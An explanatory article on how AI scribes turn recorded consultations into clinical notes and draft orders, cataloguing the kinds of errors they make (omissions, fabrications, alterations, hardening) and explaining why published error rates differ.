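# Errors and safety monitoring in AI systems that write clinical notes and draft medical orders

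## How a consultation becomes a signed note and a drafted order

An ambient AI scribe is software that records a consultation between a clinician and a patient and drafts the clinical note from the recording. Doctors have dictated notes for decades, but they compose a dictated note themselves. An ambient scribe uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to select what belongs in the note from the ordinary conversation and word it. The draft becomes part of the patient's medical record at sign-off, when the clinician accepts it. Since 2025 some products have also drafted prescriptions, test requests and referrals from the same recording. These orders take effect only once a clinician signs them.

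In an invented consultation, Ruth, who is 54, comes to a clinic in the United States with her husband. For three days she has had a burning pain when she urinates. The doctor asks about fever, and she answers "uh-uh". When the doctor asks about allergies, she says she has none, and her husband adds that penicillin gives him a rash. The doctor presses over her kidneys and says aloud that there is no tenderness. The doctor tells Ruth that it looks like a bladder infection and that she should take nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic, for five days and give a urine sample for the laboratory. She should also keep taking amlodipine, her blood pressure drug, and call if she gets a fever.

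### From sound to text

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, describes a chain that runs from a microphone to a transcript, a draft, the clinician's review and the final record. The microphone, usually the one in a phone, tablet or desktop computer, produces an audio recording, which is sometimes processed. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* advises buyers to ask whether a product reduces background noise, boosts weak signals or cuts out interruptions and long silences. Anything that nobody says aloud is missing from the recording, so if Ruth's doctor had examined her in silence, it would contain no examination.

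Speech recognition turns the audio into text. The program predicts the most probable next word from the audio signal and from the words it has already transcribed, as Digital Rights Watch's *Off the Record*, a discussion paper from an Australian campaign group, explains. Researchers usually measure its accuracy by the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the program got wrong, D the number it dropped, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words in a correct reference transcript. O'Kane and colleagues report that professional human transcribers score around 6%. The measure weights every word equally, which suits a clinical conversation badly. Ruth's "uh-uh" is one word among perhaps two thousand, but it is her whole answer about fever. O'Kane and colleagues also report that recognition software often gets such sounds wrong or drops them.

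The software must also work out who spoke. This step, called diarisation, uses the audio and text to produce a transcript with a speaker label on each utterance. In Ruth's case, if the program runs the couple's voices together, it can attribute her partner's penicillin rash to her and record an allergy she does not have, even if it transcribes every word correctly. NHS England's guidance therefore includes a question for suppliers about whether users can see the transcript and reassign speech to the right person.

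### From transcript to draft note

The language model receives the labelled transcript and a template that sets the note's headings and style. In some products it also receives material from the patient's existing record. Abridge, a US scribe company, advertises notes that draw on earlier visits, the health system's guidelines and the clinician's preferences. The added material makes the note fuller, but it also means that a sentence in the draft may not come from the conversation.

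The resulting note most often follows a traditional four-part layout. The history covers what the patient reports, along with current drugs and allergies. Ruth's would say that she has had three days of burning on passing urine, has no fever or known drug allergies, and takes amlodipine. The examination records what the clinician found, here no tenderness over the kidneys. The assessment is the clinician's judgement of what is wrong, here a probable bladder infection. The plan lists what happens next: nitrofurantoin for five days, a urine culture, continue amlodipine, call if fever develops.

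Reducing the conversation to those few lines differs from transcription because a note has to leave out most of the speech, whereas a transcript is right if it matches it. O'Kane and colleagues point out that choosing what is relevant and what can safely be left out requires judgement. NHS England's guidance distinguishes extractive summaries, which lift material directly from the transcript, from abstractive ones, which combine information into new text. An abstractive sentence is harder to check because no single line of the transcript corresponds to it. Like the speech recogniser, the model generates text by probability, so the draft can omit something Ruth said, add something nobody said or get a detail wrong, and still read smoothly.

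The system can also use the same transcript to produce other documents, such as referral letters, plain-language summaries for the patient and suggested clinical codes. In one comparison of products cited by O'Kane and colleagues, a first draft appeared about a minute after a 15-minute consultation.

### Into the record, and sign-off

The draft then has to reach the electronic health record, the software in which a clinic or hospital keeps its patients' files. With most products in that comparison, the clinician had to copy and paste it. NHS England considers a direct connection essential, saying that copying by hand introduces errors and that a disconnected tool can put a note in the wrong patient's file. With a direct connection, the draft may be in the record software before anyone has approved it. Abridge (2025) states in a press release that Epic, the largest vendor of record systems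 in the United States, automatically maps Abridge's drafts for hospital inpatients into the type of note the clinician has chosen.

The clinician then reads and edits the draft, and some products help with this. In Abridge, clinicians can highlight a passage to see the part of the transcript behind it, a feature the company calls Linked Evidence. According to a hospital's training slides on Abridge, they can open the tab with this feature only before they sign. Products also differ in how long they keep the audio and transcript. O'Kane and colleagues describe automatic deletion as preferable where appropriate. Deletion protects privacy, but it also removes the only record anyone could later compare the note against.

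At sign-off, the edited draft becomes a medical record with a clinician's name on it. In its guidance, NHS England tells organisations to make sure that users review and approve every output before any further action. Ruth's doctor has perhaps a dozen lines to read, and the next patient is waiting. Rob Hosking, who chairs the technology committee of Australia's college of general practitioners, told Wisbey (2025), in *GPs' AI scribe use doubles in one year*, that doctors in a hurry want to "just hit import", although the tools make mistakes and "you must check every time".

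### How software drafts an order

An order is an instruction for someone else to carry out, such as for a pharmacist to dispense a drug or a laboratory to run a test. A note can say "nitrofurantoin for five days" and any doctor will understand it, but a medication order has to state the drug, dose, route (such as by mouth or by injection), frequency and duration, normally each in its own field.

Software that works from speech must first find the orders in the conversation. Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) ran a competition on this task, described in *Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction*. Medically trained annotators went through doctor-patient conversations, including some mock consultations, and wrote out the orders a doctor would have entered. Six teams then tried to reproduce those orders with language models. For each order, the program had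 to supply a description, a type (medication, laboratory test, imaging or follow-up), a reason, and the line numbers of the supporting dialogue.

In their worked example, a doctor puts a patient with worsening heart failure on Lasix, a diuretic, at 40 milligrams a day, asks for a blood test in a month or so, and says to continue omeprazole for reflux. The correct answer contains only two orders, the Lasix and the blood test. It omits omeprazole because the patient was already on it and the doctor did not explicitly renew it. By the same rule, Ruth's amlodipine belongs in her note, but a program that also queued a new prescription for it would be wrong. Other orders are only implicit. Karim and Uzuner (2025) observe in their competition entry, *Assessing Large Language Models for Structured Medical Order Extraction*, that a reader often has to piece an order together from several turns of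 dialogue, and that roughly a fifth of the annotated orders have no reason attached.

On a test set of 100 conversations with 255 orders, the best team achieved an F1 score of 81.8 out of 100. F1 falls when a program misses an order or invents one. The winning entry used GPT-4, a model several generations old by late 2026, so the result is better evidence of the task's difficulty than of current products' performance.

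Even a system with a perfect score could not get a complete prescription from the words "Lasix 40 milligrams a day" alone, because they give a drug, a dose and a frequency but no route or duration. The software can leave these gaps for the clinician or fill them. It transcribes a field when it takes the value from what the clinician said, and infers the field when it takes the value from somewhere else.

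Vendors present inference as a selling point. Oracle (2026), whose health division sells a record system, announced on 2 February 2026 that its Clinical AI Agent would draft orders in the United States for laboratory tests, imaging, new and refilled prescriptions and follow-up appointments. Oracle says the software evaluates earlier orders, the patient's order history, the physician's "favorites" and the organisation's preferences "to complete contextually appropriate orders for the patient", which the physician then reviews and approves. According to a trade summary, HLTH's *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent Adds Automated Order Creation Features* (2026), when the clinician mentions a medication, the system infers the likely dose, frequency and preferred pharmacy. Oracle's release does not name those fields, and it calls the drafts "highly accurate" without giving a figure.

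Abridge began a pilot of outpatient medication orders inside Epic in June 2025 and later added other types of order, including laboratory tests, imaging, referrals, procedures and immunisations. Abridge writes in its *Product Pulse*, also a vendor's statement, that its software interprets the clinician's spoken intent and suggests orders that fit the health system's order catalogue and preference lists. A preference list is a set of ready-made orders, often with a usual dose and frequency filled in, so doctors don't have to build each prescription from scratch.

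With such a list behind it, a product might draft Ruth's prescription like this:

| Field | Value in the drafted order | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Nitrofurantoin | The doctor's words |
| Dose | 100 mg | Default on the preference list |
| Route | By mouth | Default on the preference list |
| Frequency | Twice a day | Default on the preference list |
| Duration | Five days | The doctor's words |

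The defaults here are ordinary and probably what the doctor wanted, but the doctor can confirm only the drug and the duration by checking the draft against the transcript. Nitrofurantoin comes in one form taken twice a day and another taken four times a day, and the recording doesn't show which one Ruth should have. To check an inferred field, a clinician has to know about the drug and the patient, and a tool such as Linked Evidence can't supply that knowledge if the clinician never spoke the value.

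### Three levels of authority

At the lowest level of authority, software drafts text. A mistake in Ruth's history does no harm until somebody reads the note and acts on it, which may happen months later or never. At the next level, software drafts an order, such as a prescription, which goes to the pharmacy as soon as the doctor signs it. At the highest level, software acts without prior sign-off, and any human check comes afterwards. Utah is testing this with prescription renewals.

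NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* distinguishes products that only transcribe, summarise and draft for a clinician's review from those meant for automated clinical actions. Hospitals may find this boundary harder to see, because a software update can move a product up a level. Oracle, for example, added orders to an agent that its customers already used for notes. Epic's AI Charting, released on 4 February 2026 according to *Major EHR vendors expand AI tools* (2026), drafts notes and suggested orders together during the visit. In the opinion piece *Beyond AI Scribes*, Akula (2026), a data architect at a Texas health system, argues that a tool that queues a prescription "is something else entirely" and complains that most health systems treat the step from notes to orders as a routine upgrade.

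### How many clinicians use ambient scribes

Published adoption figures vary widely and measure different things. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (Graetz and a colleague at Emory University, 2026) found that 1,744 of the 2,784 US hospitals using Epic, or 62.6%, had adopted an ambient tool by June 2025. The count includes every hospital whose parent health system had installed a tool or was installing one, and excludes the majority of US hospitals, which do not use Epic.

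Use by individual clinicians is lower. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2026) describes an academic health system that offered a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians at once in January 2025. By 31 March, about half had tried it, and it had contributed to 20.1% of visit notes. Akula cites a 2026 survey of more than 3,100 US physicians by the professional network Doximity, in which 29% used voice-based documentation. Less than a year earlier, the figure was 20%.

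The surveys available for England cover the whole United Kingdom and mostly concern general practitioners (GPs). *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of 1,003 GPs in August 2025, found that 14% used a scribe and another 39% intended to start soon. Those figures are probably well out of date. *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care* (Robinson, 2026) reported that NHS England's Midlands region chose the company Heidi as its sole supplier in July 2026. Heidi claims to support 1.8 million NHS appointments a month and to have "one in two UK GPs" among its users, though it is not clear how often a doctor must use the product to count as a user.

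In Australia, a reader poll by newsGP, the news service of the GPs' college, put AI scribe use at 22% in August 2024 and 40% in November 2025, but a May 2026 survey of 1,535 GPs found only 18.7%. The Medical Republic's *How many GPs are actually using AI scribes?* (2026), from one of the survey's two sponsors, attributes the gap mainly to wording. The newsGP poll asked about scribes "in your general practice", so a doctor could answer yes because a colleague used one, while the later survey asked whether the doctor personally used one for consulting. About one in five is therefore the better estimate of personal use. Among GPs who used a scribe, 37.3% ran it in at least four of every five consultations.

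## The kinds of error found in AI-written notes

Audits of AI scribes often sort errors into four classes: omission, addition, wrong output, and irrelevant or misplaced text. Hose, Handley and colleagues (2025) introduced this scheme in *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI* and tried it on a chatbot's answers to patients and on notes from one scribe. Biro and colleagues (2025) used it in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* to compare two commercial products. Medical residents read aloud to the products from scripts based on 11 real outpatient visits and marked the errors in the draft notes. Two researchers then classified each error.

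| Class | Definition | Example from the drafts | Closest plain term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out key information | The ear examination doesn't say which ear | Omission |
| Addition | Adds inappropriate or irrelevant information | The patient mentions no recent flare-ups, but the note has a drug helping with them | Fabrication, usually |
| Wrong output | Gives an incorrect response | The note links the wrong test with the contrast dye | Alteration |
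| Irrelevant or misplaced text | Technically correct, but wrong for the clinical context | The note dwells on steroid injections that have no bearing on the visit | None |

These definitions are loose, probably because Hose and colleagues wrote the scheme for generative AI of any kind. For clinical notes, it is more useful to define errors by comparing the draft with what happened in the consultation. An omission is information from the consultation that the note should include but does not. A fabrication, which many studies call a hallucination, is content with no basis in the consultation. An alteration is an incorrect version of something a speaker said.

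*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) compares seven products using this three-way division, under slightly different names. Its example of an omission is a note that leaves out that the patient gets up at night to urinate. A note that says the symptoms have lasted a week when the patient said a year contains an alteration. The paper's example of a fabrication is "no chest pain" in a consultation where nobody mentioned chest pain. Another doctor will read that as the answer to a question and may not ask again.

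Misplaced text fits none of the three terms, because the content is true. Often it only wastes the reader's time, but sometimes it changes the meaning, because doctors use the section a statement appears in to judge where it came from. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians in California who used Abridge's scribe in outpatient clinics. Several had found test results or their own conclusions in the patient history section, and one said that the draft gave the clinician's diagnosis "as if the patient said it".

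All these classes describe errors in the finished note without identifying their cause. For example, a note could name the wrong side of the body because a word was misheard or because the language model reworded a correct transcript. Some schemes use narrower categories. *A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis* (2026), which concerns software for taking patients' histories, has separate categories for reversing a positive or negative finding and for an interpretation stronger than the information supports. The second is close to what some auditors call hardening, which means changing a plan, option or possibility into something done or certain.

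### What the largest census counted

The most detailed inventory so far is in *One note in three*, by Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026). They ran 142 consultations, all simulated or written for research, through three commercial products, which they call Scribes A, B and C. They then used AI models to search the notes for errors and to try to refute each error found. Of the 618 findings that were not refuted, they classed 207 as wrong output, 181 as additions, 143 as omissions and 46 as irrelevant or misplaced text. The other 41 fitted no class.

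They also grouped the findings by similarity. The largest group, with 111 findings, concerns allergies and medication. Six of the others illustrate most of the ways in which a note can go wrong:

| What went wrong | Findings | Distinct errors (estimate) | Consultations | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 | A, B, C |
| Working diagnosis missing | 53 | 32 | 22 | A |
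| "Yesterday" and the like turned into calendar dates | 44 | 20 | 17 | B, C |
| Examination recorded for a telephone consultation | 42 | 13 | 10 | B, C |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | Not published | 11 | A, B, C |
| Withdrawn splint recorded as applied | 11 | 2 | 1 | A, B |

One error can count as several findings, because Fox and colleagues searched every note twelve times, mostly for one kind of mistake at a time, and did not merge the results. An invented name that turned up in three searches counts as three findings. When they had a model group the findings that a single correction would fix, the 618 findings came to about 265 distinct errors. A cruder method, based on how similar the descriptions were, gave between 352 and 529. The number of consultations is a better guide than the number of findings to how widespread a problem is. The product column shows only which products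 each type appeared in, since Scribe A wrote two notes per consultation and the others wrote one.

### Misheard words and confused speakers

If an interpreter makes a mistake, an AI scribe can reproduce the interpreter's words perfectly and still produce a note that is wrong about the patient. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) tested two products on simulated consultations in English and Spanish, with mistakes scripted into the interpreters' lines. More than half of the mistakes reached the products' notes.

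Speech recognition adds errors of its own. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (Nolan and Burke, 2026) compared transcripts from Google's NotebookLM with a physician's own transcripts of 12 encounters between medical students and people playing patients. In an average encounter of 2,226 words, the program dropped 51 words, got 22 wrong and inserted 9, a word error rate of just under 4%. About 19 errors per encounter changed the meaning of a word or phrase, and eight of those involved medical terms, such as angina, troponin and carotid artery. Giving the program the expected terms in advance made no difference.

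Patients spoke about a quarter of the words, but roughly half of the meaning-changing errors were in the transcription of their speech. When Nolan and Burke had people re-enact six of the encounters in a quiet room with a closer microphone and no overlapping speech, the meaning-changing errors fell from 19 to 10 per encounter. NotebookLM is a general-purpose tool and the tests date from mid-2025, so the study is better evidence of where transcription fails than of how often current AI scribes fail. Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025) also point out in *Beyond human ears* that speech recognition makes more mistakes with Black patients than with white patients.

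Some transcription errors are obvious from the text, and others are not. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* includes both kinds. No dentist would accept "the upper left K9 is measly angulated", but "upper left canine" in place of "upper right canine" reads as plausible and could lead to the removal of a healthy tooth. AI-written notes contain the same two kinds of error. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a Toronto comparison of six scribes, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) found that a "Colles fracture", a break near the wrist, had become a "dog fracture". Fox and colleagues found a patient who recalled a result of about 7.7% on a long-term blood sugar test, which the note gave as a definite 7.0%, an error nobody could spot from the note alone.

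AI systems also mislabel speakers. Even with two people in the room, NotebookLM got about 15 changes of speaker wrong per encounter, and about five of those mistakes altered the meaning. Labeling is harder with more people. Two of the six products that Ha and colleagues tested often failed to tell more than two speakers apart, and their notes then attributed a third person's statements to the patient. Ruth's note could list her husband's penicillin allergy for this reason. Clinicians interviewed by Guo and colleagues described similar errors in real clinics, including a draft that attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient and another that included a chemotherapy order for a different patient because a nurse had come in to discuss it.

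AI-written notes can also contain errors about people the patient mentions. In one consultation in the Fox census, Scribe C moved breast cancer from the patient's maternal grandmother to her mother. This matters because doctors estimate inherited risk partly from how closely the patient is related to the person who had the disease. The family history in that one consultation produced 18 findings.

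Better speech recognition would not remove errors that arise after transcription. Ha and colleagues rated transcripts and notes separately and found that better transcripts did not mean better notes. Two products wrote excellent notes from transcripts rated good, while a third had excellent transcripts but its notes were rated good.

### Details left out

A missing detail is an omission only if it belonged in the note, and clinicians can disagree about that. The missing diagnoses in the Fox census are unusually clear cases. In one consultation, the clinician explains that the illness looks like gastroenteritis, an infection of the gut. The draft includes the advice based on this diagnosis but not the diagnosis itself, so a colleague who reads it later won't see the reason for the advice.

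All 53 findings of this kind came from Scribe A, and they appeared with both note templates the researchers used. Fox and colleagues therefore attribute them to that product's note format. If this is correct, the supplier could probably fix most of them with one change, which is not true of omissions that depend on what a model happens to select.

Omissions elsewhere are more scattered. Ha and colleagues found them in the output of all six products, most often in the account of the present illness, the social history or the patient's habits. Draper and colleagues list family history and smoking among their examples. They also noticed that each product wrote summaries of about the same length for every consultation, although the one about headaches lasted around 5 minutes and the one about diarrhoea around 11. A product that writes to a fixed length has to leave out more of a long conversation.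 However, they found no reliable link between the length of a summary and the number of errors in it, so a longer note isn't necessarily safer.

AI-written notes can leave out a patient's negative answers. Several of the clinicians in California said they had to add back symptoms that the patient had denied, and some found that the draft left out screening questions unless the answer was positive. Doctors ask many of these questions to rule something out. Ruth's lack of fever, for instance, is part of the reason for thinking that the infection has not reached her kidneys, so a note that omits it gives less support for the same diagnosis.

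Notes can also omit advice. Sixteen findings in the Fox census involve instructions about staying off work, including one to a patient who was a nurse. In another ten, the note made an urgent warning sound less urgent. One clinician told a patient to make contact urgently if they had sudden weight gain, but Scribe A's note listed it as a reason to book a routine appointment. Fox and colleagues class these ten as wrong output because the advice remains in a weaker form.

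Some clinicians now say aloud what the recording would otherwise miss. One told Guo and colleagues about describing a rash aloud, including which arm it was on, when a patient only pointed to it. In a simulation by Menz and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, giving the scribe video as well as sound removed almost all the omissions from medication histories.

### Blanks filled with invented specifics

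When the software lacks a detail, it sometimes supplies a plausible one instead of leaving a gap. The 93 findings about identity, the largest group outside allergies and medication, are cases of this. One patient gives his name as John Smith, and Scribe C's note describes him as "a 32-year-old woman". In another recording the name is inaudible, and the same product calls the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Several of Scribe A's notes describe the patient as female from the first line, although nobody has mentioned the patient's sex.

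This group is inflated because Fox and colleagues gave the products no patient record. A scribe connected directly to the record system could take the name and sex from the patient's file, which would probably prevent most of the 93 findings. The products could not have known these details, but they could have left them blank or marked the name as inaudible. Failing to leave a gap matters for more than names, because a patient's file cannot supply speech that was drowned out by noise. Fox and colleagues did not count how often the products left a gap, so the census shows that they invent details but not how often they do so when a detail is missing.

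The invented dates are weaker evidence. A patient says that a pain "started yesterday", and Scribe C writes "beginning mid-morning on August 9, 2026". In ordinary use, a scribe knows the date of the visit and may reasonably convert "yesterday" into a date. In the census, the products used the day the researchers ran the recordings. The identity and date groups together make up 137 of the 618 findings (22%). Anyone using the census to judge a scribe with access to patient records should treat these findings with caution.

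A separate group of 21 findings, drawn from two consultations, is harder to excuse. In one consultation, the note changes "last December" to December 2025, but the patient never mentioned a year, and 2025 does not fit the age the patient gave.

Other fabrications concern the illness itself, where the record would be of little help. Fox and colleagues found 28 cases of made-up or reversed details about symptoms, such as disturbed sleep that nobody had mentioned. Another 20 involved advice that the clinician did not give or questions that nobody asked. In one, the clinician asked whether a previous doctor had explained the risks of aspirin, but the note states that the patient received this advice during the consultation. If the patient later had a bleed, the note would be false evidence that the clinician had warned them.

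Draper and colleagues found that a scribe had recorded a non-smoker as a pipe smoker. Four of the seven products in their study also added a diagnosis that the clinician had not made, all in the same scenario about a prostate problem. The diagnosis was usually benign enlargement of the prostate. This is a sensible guess, probably because the model writes what usually follows such a history. Invented text will therefore tend to be what a reader expects to see.

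### History written up as an examination

In one telephone consultation in the Fox census, the clinician says they would normally examine the patient at this point but can't over the phone. Scribe C's note still has a physical examination section describing the rash. In ten consultations, Scribes B and C recorded examinations that had not happened, producing 42 findings and about 13 distinct errors. Fox and colleagues had no reliable list of the other remote consultations, so they could not calculate how often telephone consultations lead to this error.

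These errors are classed as additions, although the symptoms often do come from the conversation. The software fabricates the examination. Doctors give a colleague's description of a rash more weight than a patient's, and may decide from it that nobody needs to look at the rash again. In the census, AI models grading from a written scale rated all 42 findings as critical, meaning that the error could plausibly change what a clinician does.

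The note's template is a likely cause. It has a standard heading for the examination, and a model that has learned to complete the template will tend to put something there. Ha and colleagues saw a milder form of this error, with three of their six products placing information under the examination heading in consultations that had no examination. Similarly, in 13 of the Fox findings, the note listed an unmeasured or garbled value among the clinician's own readings. One patient reported a home temperature reading of 37°C, and Scribe C's note listed it as an observed 13.7°C.

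### Plans, negatives and changes of mind

Much of a consultation is about things that haven't happened yet or may not be true. Hardening is the error of recording these things as fact. In one of the scenarios that Fox and colleagues wrote for the census, the clinician wants an ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and plans to arrange it with reception if a slot is free. The note records the ECG as done at the clinic that day. A colleague who reads this has no reason to book the test, and might assume the result was normal because the note doesn't mention it.

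All three products made errors of this kind, in 11 consultations. In another 14 findings, the note turned options into decisions, for example by listing a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. These counts are probably underestimates. The models that checked the findings rejected a suspected error if the note's wording could reasonably be defended, and how firmly a speaker meant something is often debatable. They upheld only 4.5% of the suspected errors from the search for hardening, the lowest share of any category.

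AI-written notes can also state a diagnosis with more certainty than the clinician expressed. "I say 'possibly this'… and the AI writes it as if it's definitive," one clinician told Guo and colleagues. Another found that the draft stated a diagnosis as confirmed unless the clinician said explicitly that the tests were meant to confirm it. A specialist described writing "low suspicion for lupus" rather than ruling the disease out, partly for legal protection. Doctors choose such phrases carefully, and a summary that drops two or three hedging words can read better than the original but change its meaning.

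A negative often depends on a single word. Topaz and colleagues describe a case in which older dictation software changed "normal vascular flow" to "no vascular flow" and the patient had an unnecessary procedure. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (2026), a review of the research, lists negation among the errors that persist across clinical settings and reports that software misheard or lost more than 94% of "yes/no" cues. People also contradict themselves as they think, and Draper and colleagues suggest that answers such as "no, no, no, no, yes" may explain why all the products they tested struggled with certain scenarios.

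Some errors don't come from mishearing. In one consultation in the Fox census, the patient complained of inflamed knees and the examination found them swollen and red. Scribe C had both statements to work from, but in its note the patient denies swelling and redness. There were 16 findings of this type, from four consultations.

One error, involving a splint, did not fit anywhere in Fox and colleagues' scheme. A clinician proposes a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, then immediately withdraws the proposal: "not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Notes from two products record the spica as applied, and some of them give a different plan further down. The software treated a withdrawn proposal as the final decision, rather than inventing the splint or simply losing a "not". In plain terms, this is an alteration, because the clinician did mention the splint and the note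 misstates what was decided about it.

The eleven findings come from a single consultation and amount to about two distinct errors, too few to generalize from on their own. Interviews in California suggest that the problem is wider. Clinicians there told Guo and colleagues that a draft could keep an earlier version of the patient's story unless somebody explicitly restated the correction. Patients often revise their accounts, for instance when they remember halfway through the consultation that the pain began before the fall.

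### What a reader can see

A clinician checking a draft can find a fabrication or an alteration by reading it. Biro and colleagues point out that to find an omission, the clinician has to remember what is missing, which becomes harder after seeing several more patients. Ruth's doctor might well notice a penicillin allergy that she doesn't have, but if the draft leaves out her answer about fever, nothing in it will remind the doctor.

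Omissions are harder to check for than errors in what the note says, even with the transcript. A clinician can check a sentence in the note by finding the lines that support it, but to find omissions they must read the whole conversation and decide at each point whether the note should include it. Fox and colleagues timed an outside clinician who judged 16 suspected errors from their census. Each case took less than 90 seconds when the note and a quotation from the transcript were enough to judge it. The slowest case, a missing diagnosis, took almost 14 minutes and was the only one that required the entire transcript. This is a single example, so it gives only a rough idea of the effort involved.

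Clinicians may not notice an error even when it is visible in the note. A temperature of 13.7°C stands out, but a made-up exact date or normal examination looks like careful work. Fox and colleagues expect clinicians to miss such errors, although they did not test this. Another doctor who reads the note a year later has no memory of the consultation and perhaps no recording of it, so a fabrication looks like any other fact. An omission is ambiguous, because a note that doesn't mention fever could mean that the patient had none, that nobody asked, or that the software left out the answer.

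Neither false statements nor omissions are clearly more dangerous. Draper and colleagues had four doctors rate the severity of each error, meaning the harm it could do if nobody corrected it, from one to five. Nearly 19% of the fabrications and 18% of the alterations scored four or more, compared with about 5% of the omissions. But omissions were so much more common that they made up 60% of the severe errors, so a clinician who corrected only the false statements in those summaries would have left most of them in place.

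## How often notes are wrong and why published rates differ

Published rates of invented material in AI-written medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a reporting checklist for studies of such summaries. Products do differ, but much of that range probably comes from how studies count errors. Some researchers report errors per sentence and others per note. Reviewers who flag anything worth correcting will also report far more errors than those who flag only statements nobody could defend.

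### What clinicians found in drafts

In the scripted test of two products by Biro and colleagues, two residents read each of the 11 scripts to each product, producing 44 draft notes. The residents found 127 errors, or 2.9 per note, and 31 of the notes (70%) had at least one. The products made similar numbers of errors, 66 and 61, but the types occurred in different proportions. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors. The other product's errors were 54% omissions and a quarter irrelevant or misplaced text. A senior physician had edited the scripts for clarity, so the speech was tidier than it would be in a clinic.

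Biro and colleagues do not mention any list of facts that each note had to contain, but Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) used one in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*. They played recordings of 14 simulated visits, averaging about 13 minutes, to four commercial scribes and a free one, all running on a phone in a quiet room. They then graded all 70 notes against a rubric of key elements that two clinical experts had already written for each visit.

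On average, the scribes missed or got wrong 26.3% of the key elements, or 16.4 errors per note. Omissions made up 76.3% of the errors. Two clinicians judged that about three errors per note could cause moderate to severe harm. The free product raises these averages because it missed or got wrong 46.1% of the elements. Rates for the four commercial products ranged from 16.7% to 23.3% and averaged 21.3%, which is the better figure for a hospital choosing among paid products.

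The five products also failed on different elements. Only 35.8% of elements were recorded correctly by all five, and 4.3% by none. For the other 60% or so, at least one product succeeded where another failed, so an audit of one scribe is a poor guide to what another will miss. Speech recognition explains only a small part of these failures. The commercial products' transcripts had about 14 errors each that could have affected the note, but only a fifth of those did.

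Anderson and colleagues found more than five times as many errors per note as Biro and colleagues, although Biro worked on both studies. The studies covered different products and visits, but the rubric is probably the main reason for the difference. With a rubric, every missing item counts as an error, even if a reader would not have noticed it was missing.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied real visits during a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of their own drafts, typically about four hours after the visit. They reported omissions in 18% of these drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and things said in the visit but wrongly included or attributed in 9.3%. At least one problem appeared in 32% of the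 drafts. In 5.3%, the physician thought an error could cause serious harm if it stayed in the note.

These figures are probably too low, especially for omissions, because the physicians worked from memory. They were also volunteers, and most assessed fewer than the 20 drafts they had agreed to. But they had been present at the visits. The survey asked whether the draft left out anything they would have included. This is close to what a hospital wants to know, though the answer depends on each doctor's habits.

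### From sentences to notes

The lowest figure in the published range, 1.47%, is a rate per sentence. It comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), which the scribe company TORTUS presents as its own work in *CREOLA*. The researchers had a language model write notes on 25 mock primary care consultations with each of 18 set-ups of prompt and workflow, 450 notes in all. They recruited 50 doctors to check the notes. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

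Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. The doctors judged that 84 of these could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The paper also gives an omission rate of 3.45%, which is the share of sentences in the transcripts (1,712 of 49,590) that held relevant information the notes left out. The average note had 3.8 omitted sentences and 0.4 hallucinated ones, a ratio of nine to one. The omission percentage is only a little over twice the hallucination percentage because the transcripts had many more sentences than the notes.

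A clinician signs whole notes, so the more useful figure is the chance that a note contains at least one hallucination. If each sentence has the same probability *p* of containing one, and the errors are independent, then for a note of *n* sentences:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a rate of 1.47% per sentence, a 30-sentence note, close to this study's average of 29, has about a 36% chance of containing something invented (1 − 0.9853³⁰). The chance is about 14% for a ten-sentence note and 59% for a sixty-sentence one.

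The errors in a note are probably not independent. An error in one sentence may make an error in the next more likely, because errors often share a cause. If the software confuses two speakers, it can get several sentences wrong, and a noisy recording can cause errors throughout a note. The number of errors also depends on how the system is set up. In a study by Asgari and colleagues, one set-up produced 9 hallucinated sentences in 25 notes. Another, in which the model first broke the transcript into separate facts, produced 54, more than a quarter of all the hallucinated sentences in the study.

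When errors cluster, the average number per note stays the same but fewer notes are affected. If 1.47% of sentences are hallucinated, a 30-sentence note would contain 0.44 hallucinated sentences on average. If each affected note had two, 22% of notes would be affected, and if each had three, 15% would be. The census by Fox and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much errors cluster in practice. Its 618 findings amount to about 265 distinct errors in 565 notes. If these were scattered at random, they would affect about 37% of the notes, but they affected 31%. With one of the higher estimates, 352 distinct errors, the random figure would be 46%. So if a model's true error rate is 1.47% of sentences, the 36% estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

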